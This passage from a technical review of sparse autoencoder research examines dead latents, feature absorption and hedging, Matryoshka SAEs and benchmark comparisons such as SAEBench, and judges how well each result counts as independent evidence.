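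The best evidence that there were more features to find comes from a protein model. Simon and colleagues checked SAEs trained on ESM3 against 187 known biological concepts. An SAE with 8,192 latents, most of them dead, detected 73 of the concepts. With a cure that kept the latents alive, it detected 127. Even a cured SAE with 2,048 latents detected 100. Training without the cure had therefore missed properties that the model represents. Neither paper reports a similar test on a language model.

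### Low-rank activations

Wang and colleagues linked dead latents to a property of activations that can be measured without an SAE. The *effective rank* of a set of activations is roughly the number of directions over which they spread. It is calculated from the singular values, which measure the spread along each of a set of perpendicular directions. After dividing these values by their sum to get shares pₖ, one takes

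$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big)$$

Two equal shares give an effective rank of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.4.

In several families of language models, the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, had an effective rank of about 60% of the available dimensions. The figure was about 90% for the residual stream and for the outputs of MLPs, the other main layers. In one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, 39% of the dimensions were enough to preserve over 99% of the attention output's effect on predictions, while the residual stream and MLP output each required more than 95%. This is a finding about language models, although no theory of SAEs had predicted it.

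Wang and colleagues then counted dead latents in an existing public set of SAEs for the same model. Sites with a lower effective rank, including the last two MLP layers, had more dead latents. They drew their hypothesis from this correlation, so on Zahar's condition the correlation cannot also support it.

The cure they built on the hypothesis is better evidence. They restricted the SAE's initial directions to the subspace where the activations vary most. They also used a variant of Adam, the usual optimiser. Adam bases its updates partly on a record of each weight's past gradients. If a latent has been silent for a long time, the records for its weights are out of date, and the first update after it fires can be large enough to silence it again. The variant avoids this by updating only the records of weights with a nonzero gradient. Together the two changes reduced dead latents from 87%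 to under 1% in an SAE with a million latents.

The hypothesis also implies that the new starting directions should make little difference where activations already fill the space, and Wang and colleagues found only marginal gains there. The same cure also helped Lorsa, a sparse replacement for attention layers, as they had expected. These results go beyond the original correlation, but the group says the causal mechanism is unresolved.

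### A formula for the number of deaths

Simon and colleagues give an explicit mechanism for a different cause. In some networks, a few dimensions have large values that hardly change from one input to the next, so the average activation μ is far from zero. At the start of training, before the SAE has learned any biases, a latent with encoder direction w has the pre-activation

$$w \cdot x = w \cdot \mu + w \cdot (x - \mu)$$

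The first term is the same for every input. If it is negative and much larger in magnitude than the second term ever gets, the latent is dead before training begins.

To estimate how many latents this affects, let γ be the length of μ divided by the length of σ, the list of standard deviations in each dimension. With random encoder directions, the constant term varies between latents about γ times as much as the changing term varies between inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, a normally distributed changing term should reach a maximum of about 4.26 standard deviations. The expected share of latents that ReLU keeps silent is therefore

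$$\Phi\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. This share is close to zero when γ is 1, about 20% when γ is 5, and never more than 50%, because half of the random directions point towards the average. A TopK SAE loses more latents because they must also beat their competitors. For k = 64 and a width of 8,192, a similar formula gives about 98% when γ is 15. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 both have a γ of about 15, and both started with about 98% dead.

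Across 454 layers of language, vision, protein and genomic models, γ had a rank correlation of 0.82 with deaths from ReLU and 0.89 with deaths in the TopK competition. Simon and colleagues did not publish these predictions before measuring the death rates. They first hypothesized that large values disrupt training, and changed their minds when they saw that most latents were dead from the beginning. But the formula has no constants fitted to death rates, so the rates are use-novel by Worrall's later criterion.

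This is less clear-cut because the group rescaled all activations to the same length before calculating γ. Without that step, the correlation within one vision model was reversed, at −0.61. The group had a good reason to rescale, since an activation's length does not affect which latents TopK selects, but the paper does not show whether they thought of this reason before or after seeing the reversed correlation.

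Experiments also supported the account. Latents with negative pre-activations stayed dead when the shared bias was frozen, as expected if only that bias can rescue them. Setting the bias to a typical activation at the start, which should remove the constant term, nearly eliminated the initial deaths in the middle layer of every network except Evo1, a genomic model, where 73% of latents remained dead. Almost all the variance in that layer lay along four of 4,096 directions, so the few latents aligned with them were always selected over the others. Evening out the variance across directions eliminated these deaths too. This may explain why low rank is linked to dead latents, a link that Wang and colleagues reported but did not explain.

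Bricken and colleagues had already started the bias at a typical activation in 2023, and Gao and colleagues also did this. Anthropic's 2024 recipe started it at zero. The new account explains when the starting value matters, so an old training trick is now part of a theory with confirmed new predictions.

But that content is about averages and variances, which could be the same whether or not activations are sparse combinations of features. It also explains little about the deaths in language models that prompted the cures. Simon and colleagues trained SAEs without dead latents on every language model they tried. Their formula for the share of dead latents in ReLU SAEs does not depend on width and never exceeds 50%, yet about 65% of the latents in Anthropic's 34-million-latent SAE were dead, so other causes must have contributed. The L1 penalty is an obvious candidate. When Simon and colleagues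 trained a ReLU SAE on an image model, starting with no dead latents, a strong L1 penalty killed about 80% of them.

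## Why does feature absorption occur, and did Matryoshka training predict more than its reduction?

Absorption is harder to notice than dead latents, which one can find by counting how often each latent fires. The latents involved in absorption fire regularly, seem to have clear meanings and reconstruct the activations well. To find the inputs where they should fire but don't, someone has to compare them with a property that can be checked on every input. Chanin and colleagues chose the first letter of a word, which makes it clear when a latent should fire.

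### The first-letter task

The group showed Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. For each letter they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that uses one direction in the model's activations. They then searched a public collection of JumpReLU SAEs, Gemma Scope, for the latent closest to each probe. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, but no SAE had latents that classified words as well as the probes. Latents in SAEs with low L0 were usually right when they fired but missed many words, while those in SAEs with high L0 caught more words but also fired on many wrong ones.

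The main S latent doesn't fire on the word "short", but a "short" latent does. Its cosine similarity with the S probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of the main latent's, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction. To test whether the model uses this, the group set each latent to zero in turn and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the others. Zeroing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they first removed the S direction from that latent's contribution, zeroing it made no significant difference.

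The model still represents "short" as a word that starts with S and uses that information to answer. This rules out the possibility that the S latent is faithful and the model itself treats "short" as an exception.

The group turned the test into a measure, the *absorption rate*, which takes four steps for each letter:

1. Find the main latents. Start with the single latent that best detects the letter, and add another only if this raises the F1 score (which takes both misses and false alarms into account) by more than 0.03. This allows for harmless splitting, such as separate latents for upper-case and lower-case L.
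2. Collect the words that the probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent.
3. Estimate the effect of switching off each latent on these words. Count a word as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe, and its effect exceeds the next largest by at least 1.
4. Divide the number of absorbed words by the number that the probe classifies correctly.

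The group set these thresholds by looking at the data, but thought a fairly wide range would work as well. The rate is more likely to be too low than too high, because it leaves out words on which several latents share the absorbed direction and words on which the main latent fires weakly. The metric also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because attention has by then copied the first letter to the end of the prompt.

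Absorption was more common in wider SAEs and at lower L0, and it varied a lot between letters. It also occurred in SAEs trained with an L1 penalty on two other models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, and in TopK SAEs trained on Llama. Changing the width or sparsity could reduce absorption but never removed it.

### Why a silent latent lowers the loss

Let p be the direction of a general feature, such as "starts with S", and c the direction of a more specific one, such as "short". Both have length 1, and they are perpendicular. Suppose that c is present in 20% of the inputs that contain p and never occurs without it. Each of these inputs is then either p alone or p + c, and an SAE with two latents can reconstruct both exactly in two ways:

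| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Parent latent writes | p | p |
| Child latent writes | c | p + c |
| Active on p | Parent | Parent |
| Active on p + c | Parent and child | Child only |
| Mean L0 | 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 1.2 | 1.0 |

Absorption reduces the number of active latents per input by a fifth of a latent on average, without reducing accuracy. It only requires the parent latent's encoder direction to be p − c instead of p. The dot product of p − c with p is still 1, but with p + c it is 1 − 1 = 0, so the parent latent does not activate on p + c.

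The L1 penalty also rewards going part of the way. Chanin and colleagues prove this for a parent latent that reads along p − δc and a child latent that writes c + δp, where δ runs from 0 (no absorption) to 1 (complete absorption). Reconstruction is exact for every δ, and the two activations on p + c add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as δ rises. Their proof lets the child's decoder direction grow longer than 1. If we hold its length at 1, as the 2023 designs did, the sum becomes

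$$1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$$

which also falls all the way, from 2 to about 1.41.

A limit on L0 rewards only complete absorption, because a weakly active latent counts as much as a strong one. To test whether this incentive is enough to cause absorption, the group trained a BatchTopK SAE with k = 2 on artificial data with twelve features, including one parent and its child. Inputs contain 2.14 features on average, slightly more than k. Absorption reduces the average number of latents needed to 1.9, and the SAE did absorb the parent. Removing the L1 penalty, which fixed shrinkage, therefore does not prevent absorption.

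The group's main toy experiment, which used four features, four latents and an L1 penalty, isolates the cause. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When the group changed one feature so that it occurred only together with another, its parent, the SAE absorbed the parent but still recovered the two unrelated features.

### Does the explanation reach beyond the first case?

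Researchers proposed the explanation after finding gaps in first-letter latents, so reproducing those gaps in a toy model adds no independent support. But the explanation implies much more than these gaps.

The explanation also applies outside spelling. Any general feature with common special cases should develop gaps, and the Arabic latent that missed "al-" in 2023 fits this. Bussmann and colleagues found another case in a four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on "she", "her", "girl" and female names. In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent no longer fired on "Lily" or "Sue", which each had their own latent. As the explanation predicts, the names became exceptions once the dictionary had room for them.

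It also implies that absorption will often be incomplete. If the parent feature has strength a and the child has strength b, a parent latent that reads along p − δc outputs

$$\max(0,\; a - \delta b)$$

so it fires more weakly the stronger the child is. In a version of the toy model where the parent's strength varied, this latent fired at 0.22 when both features had strength 1, at 0.12 when the parent's strength was 0.9, and not at all when it was 0.75. The formula gives the same values for δ = 0.78. Nor does the hierarchy have to be strict. When the child occurred without the parent 5% of the time, the parent latent still fired at only 0.67 when both were present. Chanin and colleagues call this *partial absorption*.

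The trends in real SAEs also follow from this explanation, because saving a latent matters more when few may fire, and a wider dictionary has more room for special cases. The paper presents the explanation and the trends together, so we can't tell whether anyone predicted the trends. But the toy model was not fitted to them, so on Zahar's condition they count in its favour.

The group also tried to change the model's answers by switching off the latent for a word's true first letter and switching on the latent for another letter. This worked better with the narrower SAEs. Even where it worked well on average, the answer changed completely for some words and not at all for others. Absorption would explain both results, though the group did not test whether the unaffected words were the absorbed ones.

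Most of this content is about autoencoders, as it was for shrinkage. But the explanation requires the language model to represent a general feature separately from its special cases. The experiment on "short" confirmed this in one instance.

### Nested dictionaries

If absorption pays because only the complete dictionary has to reconstruct the input, one remedy is to make smaller parts of it do so as well. A Matryoshka SAE, named after Russian nesting dolls, keeps its latents in a fixed order and requires several prefixes of the list to reconstruct each input on their own. Write x̂ₘ for the reconstruction from the first m latents. For a set M of prefix lengths, the loss is

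$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in M} \lVert x - \hat{x}_m \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

where the last term is the AuxK loss against dead latents. A latent at the start of the list affects every term of the sum, and one at the end affects only the last. General features therefore tend to end up first, since a small dictionary does best with latents that are useful on many inputs.

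In the example, suppose the prefixes have lengths 1 and 2, with the parent latent first. On an input p + c, if the parent latent is off, the short prefix reconstructs nothing and its squared error is 2. If the parent latent fires at strength 1, only c is missing and the error is 1. Averaged over inputs that contain p, absorption still saves 0.2 active latents, but it now adds 0.2 to the squared error. Training should keep the parent latent on unless saving one active latent is worth more than one unit of squared error.

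Matryoshka training is based on the claim that many of a model's features form hierarchies, and that a single sparsity target for the whole dictionary distorts them. The gated and TopK designs did not need this claim about activations.

### From toy data to Gemma 2 2B

Bussmann and colleagues first compared an ordinary and a Matryoshka SAE on artificial data with 20 features arranged in a tree. Parent latents in the ordinary SAE stopped firing when their children fired, while those in the Matryoshka SAE kept firing, and the directions it learned matched the true ones with only small overlaps. On the children's-story model, a Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had latents for "Lily" and "Sue" and also a latent that fired on female names without gaps. The group selected this single example to illustrate absorption.

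The main experiment used layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The group trained Matryoshka SAEs on 500 million tokens, with 65,536 latents and five prefixes, the shortest with 2,048 latents. They compared these SAEs with six older designs, including BatchTopK, which uses the same activation function. At an L0 of 40, the Matryoshka SAEs had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for BatchTopK. One latent per letter was enough to capture the first letter, whereas BatchTopK split it over three.

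The Matryoshka SAE reconstructed activations slightly worse than BatchTopK, explaining 70% of the variance compared with 72%. At higher L0, the two preserved the model's predictions about equally well. The Matryoshka SAE took about 50% longer to train. Unlike the designers of earlier variants, the Matryoshka researchers accepted a worse tradeoff between sparsity and fidelity. They said it would have been surprising not to see one, because absorption and splitting improve that tradeoff.

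### Which gains had the designers aimed at?

Bussmann and colleagues built Matryoshka training to reduce absorption and splitting, so those reductions don't count as new results. They also found less overlap between decoder directions, but this is largely the same result. In the example, a child latent's cosine similarity with its parent is 0.71 if it has absorbed the parent and 0 if it is separate.

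Three further measures don't involve letters. In *sparse probing*, researchers pick the one latent, or the few, that best detect a property, such as the language of a text, and measure how well a classifier does using only those latents. The group used 35 tasks, on professions, sentiment, languages, code and news. *Spurious correlation removal* (SCR) starts with data in which two properties always occur together, such as profession and gender. A classifier trained to recognise nurses may then rely on signs that the person is female. Researchers switch off a few latents for gender and check how much better the classifier becomes at recognising the profession. *Targeted probe perturbation* (TPP) uses a separate probe for each of several classes. Switching off the latents for one class should make that class's probe less accurate without affecting the others. High scores on SCR and TPP mean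 that the SAE keeps different properties in different latents.

Matryoshka SAEs beat all six older designs on SCR and TPP, and beat BatchTopK on sparse probing at every L0. The claim behind them gives us reason to expect this, because if general latents fire whenever the general property is present, and latents for special cases don't include the general direction, then a few latents should be enough to detect or remove that property.

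However, some of these scores also guided the design. The group chose fixed prefixes over random ones, equal weights over unequal ones, and five prefixes over three or ten. In an appendix, they mention SCR in all of these comparisons and sparse probing in one. By Worrall's later criterion, this makes the SCR and sparse probing scores weaker as independent support. The loss of support is limited, because some of the choices made only a minor difference and the group doesn't give TPP as a reason for any of them.

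The most interesting result is that Matryoshka SAEs' scores held steady or improved with width on almost every measure, while those of the other designs often fell. The group tested widths of about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents. Earlier evaluations had shown that wider SAEs often do worse on such tests, although they reconstruct activations better. The designers knew about this decline and wanted to stop it, so on a strict reading of Zahar's condition the result is no more use-novel than the fall in absorption. But their explanation, that absorption and splitting caused the decline, was risky, because nested prefixes would not have helped if wide SAEs had been getting worse at detecting professions or sentiment for some other reason.

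Together with TPP, this gives Matryoshka SAEs some confirmed excess content. This content is also more relevant than the gated SAE's, because these tests compare latents with properties that people can label in the text, not just with the activations to be reconstructed.

The advantage did not appear on a model trained to play chess, where the group measured how well latents matched known board features and how well they could reconstruct the position. Matryoshka SAEs did about as well as four older designs at low L0 and slightly worse above an L0 of 150. The group attributed the decline at high L0 to the chess model's small size, but did not explain why there was no advantage at low L0. Perhaps board features contain few hierarchies, in which case the claim predicts no advantage. This explanation would be more convincing if someone had proposed it before the test.

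### Feature hedging

The nested loss has a side effect that the same example brings out. The short prefix has to reconstruct p on 80% of the inputs and p + c on the other 20%, with a single latent. Suppose that this latent fires at a constant strength of 1. If it writes p, the average squared error is 0.2. The best it can write is the average of the inputs,

$$0.8\,p + 0.2\,(p + c) = p + 0.2\,c$$

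which lowers the error to 0.16. The parent latent then adds a little of "short" to every word that starts with S.

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, named this effect and argued that it occurs in any SAE too narrow to give correlated features their own latents. It is in several respects the opposite of absorption:

| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure for sparsity | Pressure for accurate reconstruction |
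| Latents available | One for each feature | One for only one of the features |
| Relation between the features | Hierarchy | Any correlation |
| Gets worse as the dictionary becomes | Wider | Narrower |
| Change to the parent latent | Encoder subtracts some of the child | Encoder and decoder both add some of the child |

The group trained an SAE with one latent on two features related as in the example. The latent contained about a quarter as much of the child as of the parent. This agrees well with theory, which gives a best direction of about p + 0.24c if the latent's strength can vary with the input. When the second feature merely occurred more often with the first than without it, the latent again mixed the two, unless the L1 penalty was strong. A strong penalty helped because a mixed latent also fires when only the second feature is present, which increases the penalty. When the second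 feature occurred less often with the first, the latent contained a negative amount of it. Adding a second latent eliminated the mixing for both kinds of correlation.

The group used the toy results to derive a test for real SAEs. If a latent has been representing a feature that has no latent of its own, it should lose that feature's direction once the feature gets one. They added 64 latents to a trained SAE, trained the enlarged SAE on another 250 million tokens, and gave the original SAE the same extra training. Then they measured how far the old latents' decoder directions had moved along the new ones, and subtracted the movement expected along random directions. They used the decoder because, on their account, absorption changes only the parent latent's encoder.

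On Gemma 2 2B, this measure was above zero at every width from 128 to 65,536, and far higher at widths of 4,096 and below. BatchTopK SAEs hedged more than those with an L1 penalty, which fits the toy result that the penalty can suppress hedging. The group also added a single latent to an SAE with 8,192 latents. The new latent came to fire on CSS files, which set a web page's appearance, in HTML code. The old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction fired on "rel", an attribute that web pages use to link to CSS files, among other things.

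This theory does well by the standards of the second section because the paper states what should happen to the old latents and why, the prediction could have failed, and neither absorption nor shrinkage gave any reason to expect it. The inference from a shift in the decoder to hedging is weaker. The group holds that only hedging could cause the shift, but adding latents may also lead an SAE to redistribute what its latents represent in other ways.

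Matryoshka training reduces absorption but makes hedging more severe, because the short prefixes are narrow SAEs, where hedging is worst. The absorption rate does not detect hedging, because a hedged latent still fires on every word it should. This complicates Bussmann and colleagues' conclusion that the problems of wide SAEs are "artifacts of myopic training objectives" and not fundamental limits.

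### Balancing the two faults

Because absorption subtracts some of the child from the parent's encoder and hedging adds some, Chanin and colleagues proposed giving each prefix a weight so that the two effects might cancel. In a toy model with one parent and three equally common children, a weight of 0.25 on the short prefix gave almost perfect latents. When the children occurred in 2%, 20% and 50% of the parent's inputs, no single weight worked for all three. The best compromise left slight absorption of the rarest child and slight hedging of the most common one.

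They then trained SAEs with 32,768 latents and five prefixes on Gemma 2 2B, ten times for each setting. Each prefix's weight in the loss was a fixed fraction of the next longer prefix's weight. A fraction of 0 gives an ordinary BatchTopK SAE, and 1 gives the standard Matryoshka SAE. A fraction of about 0.75 did better than either extreme on TPP, sparse probing and splitting, and absorption was still low. At that fraction, the shortest prefix has about a third of the full dictionary's weight.

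The group chose the value 0.75 after looking at the scores, so it is a fitted constant. The best value lay between the extremes, which is better evidence because the theory led the group to expect it and the procedure did not guarantee it.

SCR, unlike TPP, tended to be higher with more weight on the short prefixes. The two are supposed to measure the same thing, and the group could not explain the difference. Bussmann and colleagues had also tried giving the shorter prefixes less weight, but rejected this because it made absorption and SCR worse. Both groups therefore found that SCR was higher with more weight on the short prefixes, and their recommendations differ because they gave priority to different measures.

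### When a general latent replaces its children

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) later used "absorption" in a different sense, for cases in which one latent for a family, such as fruit, replaces separate latents for apple, banana and pear. In these cases the dictionary loses the specific latents, whereas in the "short" example the general latent fails to fire on an input it should cover.

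Their model assumes that k children are active at once, each contributing the shared direction plus a part of its own with length α. With one latent per child, reconstruction is exact and the L0 penalty is λk. A single parent latent costs only λ, but leaves a squared error of α²k. The parent alone is cheaper when

$$\lambda > \frac{\alpha^2 k}{k - 1}$$

With α = 1, the threshold is 2 for two active children and 1.25 for five. With one active child there is no threshold, so the formula does not cover "short". If a Matryoshka prefix already supplies the parent latent, each child's own part is worth encoding only when λ is below α². This threshold is lower, so on this account Matryoshka SAEs should lose child-specific detail more readily, though the group tested that only on synthetic data.

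The group tested whether decoder directions for families of nouns followed the ordering that the theory predicts, using ordinary TopK SAEs on the small language model Pythia-160M. Family size dominated their preregistered measure, so they developed another on one set of families and froze it before testing it on new ones. The predicted relation held in the new families, with partial correlations of −0.61 and −0.91 in two layers, and randomly assembled families did not show it. This counts as a full prediction, although of a loose consequence of the formula.

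The group also argues that hedging can't explain the result, because the encoder and decoder directions of the relevant latents are nearly parallel (median cosine similarity 0.94). But according to the hedging paper, hedging changes the encoder and decoder alike, so it would produce nearly parallel directions. The argument would work better against absorption in the original sense.

### Do the latents form hierarchies?

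Low absorption means that general latents stay active, but it doesn't show that general and specific latents form the hierarchies the Matryoshka design assumes. Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested for these hierarchies on images in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They trained SAEs with about 6,100 latents on CLIP, DINOv2 and the image side of Gemma 4 E2B. For most SAE designs, they linked two latents as parent and child if the parent was active in at least 90% of the cases where the child was, giving more weight to cases where the child was strongly active.

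On CLIP, an ordinary TopK SAE produced sensible hierarchies, mostly with two levels. For each linked pair, the group checked whether the images that activate the child are more alike than those that activate the parent, as they should be if the child is more specific. The TopK SAE did well on this test. The Matryoshka SAE with nested dictionaries, Bussmann and colleagues' design, scored around chance and had fewer than half as many parents as the TopK SAE. It had learned mostly general features with no clear order among them.

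This counts against the idea that nested dictionaries sort features from general to specific, though the result comes from summaries of whole images in fairly small SAEs and may not carry over to text. A different Matryoshka design, which nests the number of active latents, did better. The same dictionary has to reconstruct an image with its 64 strongest latents, with its 128 strongest, and so on. This SAE formed hierarchies up to six levels deep, with chickens under birds, and roosters and hens under chickens. It also put swimming pools and billiard tables under one "pool" latent, presumably because CLIP learns from captions.

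Building a hierarchy into an SAE's architecture did not guarantee that the hierarchy would be meaningful. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (Muchane, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) proposed an SAE that gives each general latent, or parent, its own set of specific latents, or children. In the image tests, 361 parents had 16 children each, and the children fired with their parents as intended. But many children had no recognisable meaning, and the parents were usually more specific than their children.

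Grandien and colleagues also compared how strongly parents and children fire together. Both Matryoshka designs reduced ordinary absorption, in which the parent falls silent. But every design had a substantial number of parents that fired more *weakly* as their children fired more strongly. The group presents this as a new, "soft" form of absorption, but the 2024 toy model produced the same pattern when the parent's strength varied. Another group has now found it in other models and a different medium, which is good evidence for the theory of absorption. Some of these cases may not be absorption, because a picture of an egg can give a model stronger evidence of an egg than of a chicken, and the parent latent should then be the weaker of the two.

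## Do the gains show up on tests the designers did not aim at?

The gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs came before any measure of absorption, so their absorption scores are a fair test of the strong claim that the L1 penalty was pulling latents away from the model's own features. If the claim is right, these SAEs should absorb less than a ReLU SAE. Some absorption should remain, though, because switching a parent latent off still helps an SAE stay within a limit on L0.

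### Seven designs, eight measures

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) ran the largest comparison, using the benchmark they describe in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs: ReLU with an L1 penalty, gated, TopK, BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka and p-annealing (the 2024 variant whose penalty moves from a sum of activations towards a count). They used three widths for each design (about 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents) and six levels of sparsity. The activations came from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and one of Pythia-160M. Every SAE was trained on the same 500 million tokens in the same order.

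The benchmark has eight measures. Five appeared in earlier sections: loss recovered, sparse probing, SCR, TPP and automated interpretability, in which language models write and test descriptions of latents. For *unlearning*, researchers suppress latents linked to hazardous biology and check whether the model gets biology questions wrong but still gets other questions right.

*RAVEL* tests whether latents represent different facts separately. Researchers copy some latent values from the word "Tokyo" to the word "Paris". Ideally, the model then places Paris in Japan but still says that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the target fact and at preserving the others.

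For absorption, the group replaced the yes-or-no count of 2024 with a fraction. On each word, let M be the amount of the first-letter direction that the main latents write, and A the amount that all other latents write. If M falls short of the amount in the activation itself, the score for that word is

$$\frac{A}{A + M}$$

In the earlier example, a parent latent that reads along p − δc writes 1 − δ of the general direction, and the child latent writes δ, so the score is δ. The older metric would have missed this case because the parent latent still fires.

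### What a better curve was worth

On Gemma 2 2B, at the largest width, the designs compared as follows.

| Measure | Best design at an L0 of 40–200 | ReLU SAE with L1 penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Loss recovered | BatchTopK (below 100) | Worst |
| Absorption | Matryoshka | Worst |
| RAVEL | Matryoshka | Worst |
| SCR | Matryoshka | Worst |
| TPP | Matryoshka | Worst |
| Sparse probing, one latent | Matryoshka | Best of all designs when its L0 is above 200 |

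The gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all beat the ReLU SAE on four measures that their designers did not aim at. This is the best independent evidence that the L1 penalty caused problems beyond shrinkage.

It has two weaknesses. First, shrinkage can raise the absorption score. A shrunken main latent writes too little of the first-letter direction even when no other latent has absorbed it, and the benchmark's settings count any other active latent that overlaps with that direction, however slightly, as absorbing it. Second, RAVEL runs the model on the SAE's reconstruction without adding back the error, so the ReLU SAE's poor reconstruction may lower its score. Reconstruction quality can't explain all the differences in RAVEL scores, though, because Matryoshka SAEs reconstruct worse than most other variants and still score highest.

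Among the newer designs, a better sparsity-fidelity curve was a poor predictor of results on other measures. Gated SAEs recovered more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs, but p-annealing SAEs consistently had less absorption. Matryoshka SAEs ranked fifth of seven on loss recovered at low L0, yet they led on five of the eight measures, with margins of 30–40% on absorption and SCR. The other newer designs were often hard to distinguish on measures other than fidelity.

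Wider dictionaries improved loss recovered and automated interpretability for every design. As in the Matryoshka paper, though, most designs without nesting did worse on absorption and SCR as they grew, while Matryoshka's absorption rose only slightly and its SCR improved. SCR may have fallen because the test removes a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a wider SAE. But when Karvonen and colleagues varied that number from 5 to 500, SCR still fell with width for most designs without nesting. The ReLU SAE's SCR instead improved between 16,000 and 65,000 latents, although it remained the lowest.

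Adam Karvonen and Neel Nanda worked on both Matryoshka SAEs and the benchmark, and both papers used the same layer of the same model, so Matryoshka's results are not an independent replication. RAVEL is the most useful addition because the group added it to the benchmark in March 2025, three months after the first post on Matryoshka SAEs, so it could not have guided the original design. On the smaller Pythia-160M, Matryoshka's advantage on SCR disappeared. The group suggests that small models represent professions and demographic groups less robustly, which is plausible, but nobody had predicted it.

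Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, took three of the same SAEs and ran the benchmark's search for a small set of latents that controls which country the model assigns to a city. The search selected 12,900 latents in the ReLU SAE, 2,828 in the TopK SAE and 3,654 in the Matryoshka SAE. TopK and Matryoshka therefore seem to concentrate this information in fewer latents, although an SAE with a higher L0 would tend to need more latents regardless of its design.

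Hoang and colleagues also removed single latents in many contexts and recorded how the model's scores for possible next tokens changed. In all three designs, including TopK and Matryoshka, few latents shifted these scores in a consistent direction.

### How much depends on the baseline

An earlier version of the benchmark gave the opposite result for absorption. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, December 2024), an online post that preceded the paper, reported that ReLU SAEs absorbed less than the others. The group then retrained the ReLU SAEs with Anthropic's April 2024 recipe, and the retrained versions had the most absorption of all.

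The group attributes the first result to dead latents. This fits the theory of absorption, since an SAE with many dead latents is effectively narrow and has fewer latents available for special cases. It would also mean that the ReLU SAE looked better on one measure because so many of its latents were dead.

The episode supports the general objection that the hyperparameters behind these rankings may not suit every design equally. SAEBench used one learning rate throughout. It also trained its SAEs on equal amounts of data but not with equal compute, which favours designs whose training steps need more compute, such as Matryoshka. If a new training recipe can move the baseline from one end of the absorption ranking to the other, smaller differences between designs could easily change too.

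### Probing on 113 datasets

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader version of sparse probing, with a collection of 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as judging whether a headline appeared on a front page or whether a sentence is grammatical.

The comparison covered eight SAE designs, counting the 2023 and April 2024 versions of the ReLU SAE separately. It used SAEs with about 16,000 latents that Karvonen and colleagues had trained for the benchmark. With 16 latents per task and ample data, newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant, and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in the results. The pattern was similar when training data were scarce, unbalanced or mislabelled.

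The comparison doesn't show that the designs are equal, because a trend across eight designs is hard to detect and Kantamneni and colleagues tested a width at which Matryoshka's advantages are smaller than at 65,000 latents. But if progress on fidelity since 2023 had brought latents much closer to the concepts in these tasks, a clear improvement should have appeared.

The study's main finding was that classifiers built on SAE latents did not consistently improve on ordinary ones. Chanin (2026) notes in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* that Google DeepMind's 2025 report on downstream tasks found much the same on a safety-relevant task. These results bear on whether SAEs are worth using, but give no reason to prefer one variant to another.

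### Do two training runs find the same latents?

If a model has its own set of features and a training method finds them, two runs of the method should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction, to maximize average cosine similarity. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

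For a TopK SAE with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M, only 42% of latents were shared between runs. With 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs, which both train with an L1 penalty, agreed more between runs than TopK SAEs did, even at the same sparsity.

This result counts against the strong claim. If the L1 penalty had been pulling latents away from the model's features, removing it should have made runs agree more, or at least no less. TopK was not designed to increase agreement between runs, so this failure is use-novel evidence, just as a success would have been.

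But agreement between runs doesn't by itself show that latents are right, because two runs can make the same mistake. If both absorb "starts with S" into a latent for "short", their latents will match, and both S latents will fail to fire on "short". An L1 penalty might make such shared errors more likely. Paulo and Belrose also found that many unmatched latents were easy to interpret, so TopK runs may be finding different parts of a large set of real features. That would explain the disagreement, but it would also mean that no single TopK dictionary is close to complete.

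### Tests against random dictionaries

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested SAEs on artificial data in which they knew every feature. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active on each input, and gave each SAE 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although they explained about two thirds of the variance. Only three of BatchTopK's latents had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with a true feature.

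When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, each of the four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the features, while the other three designs recovered 7–9%, mostly the most common ones.

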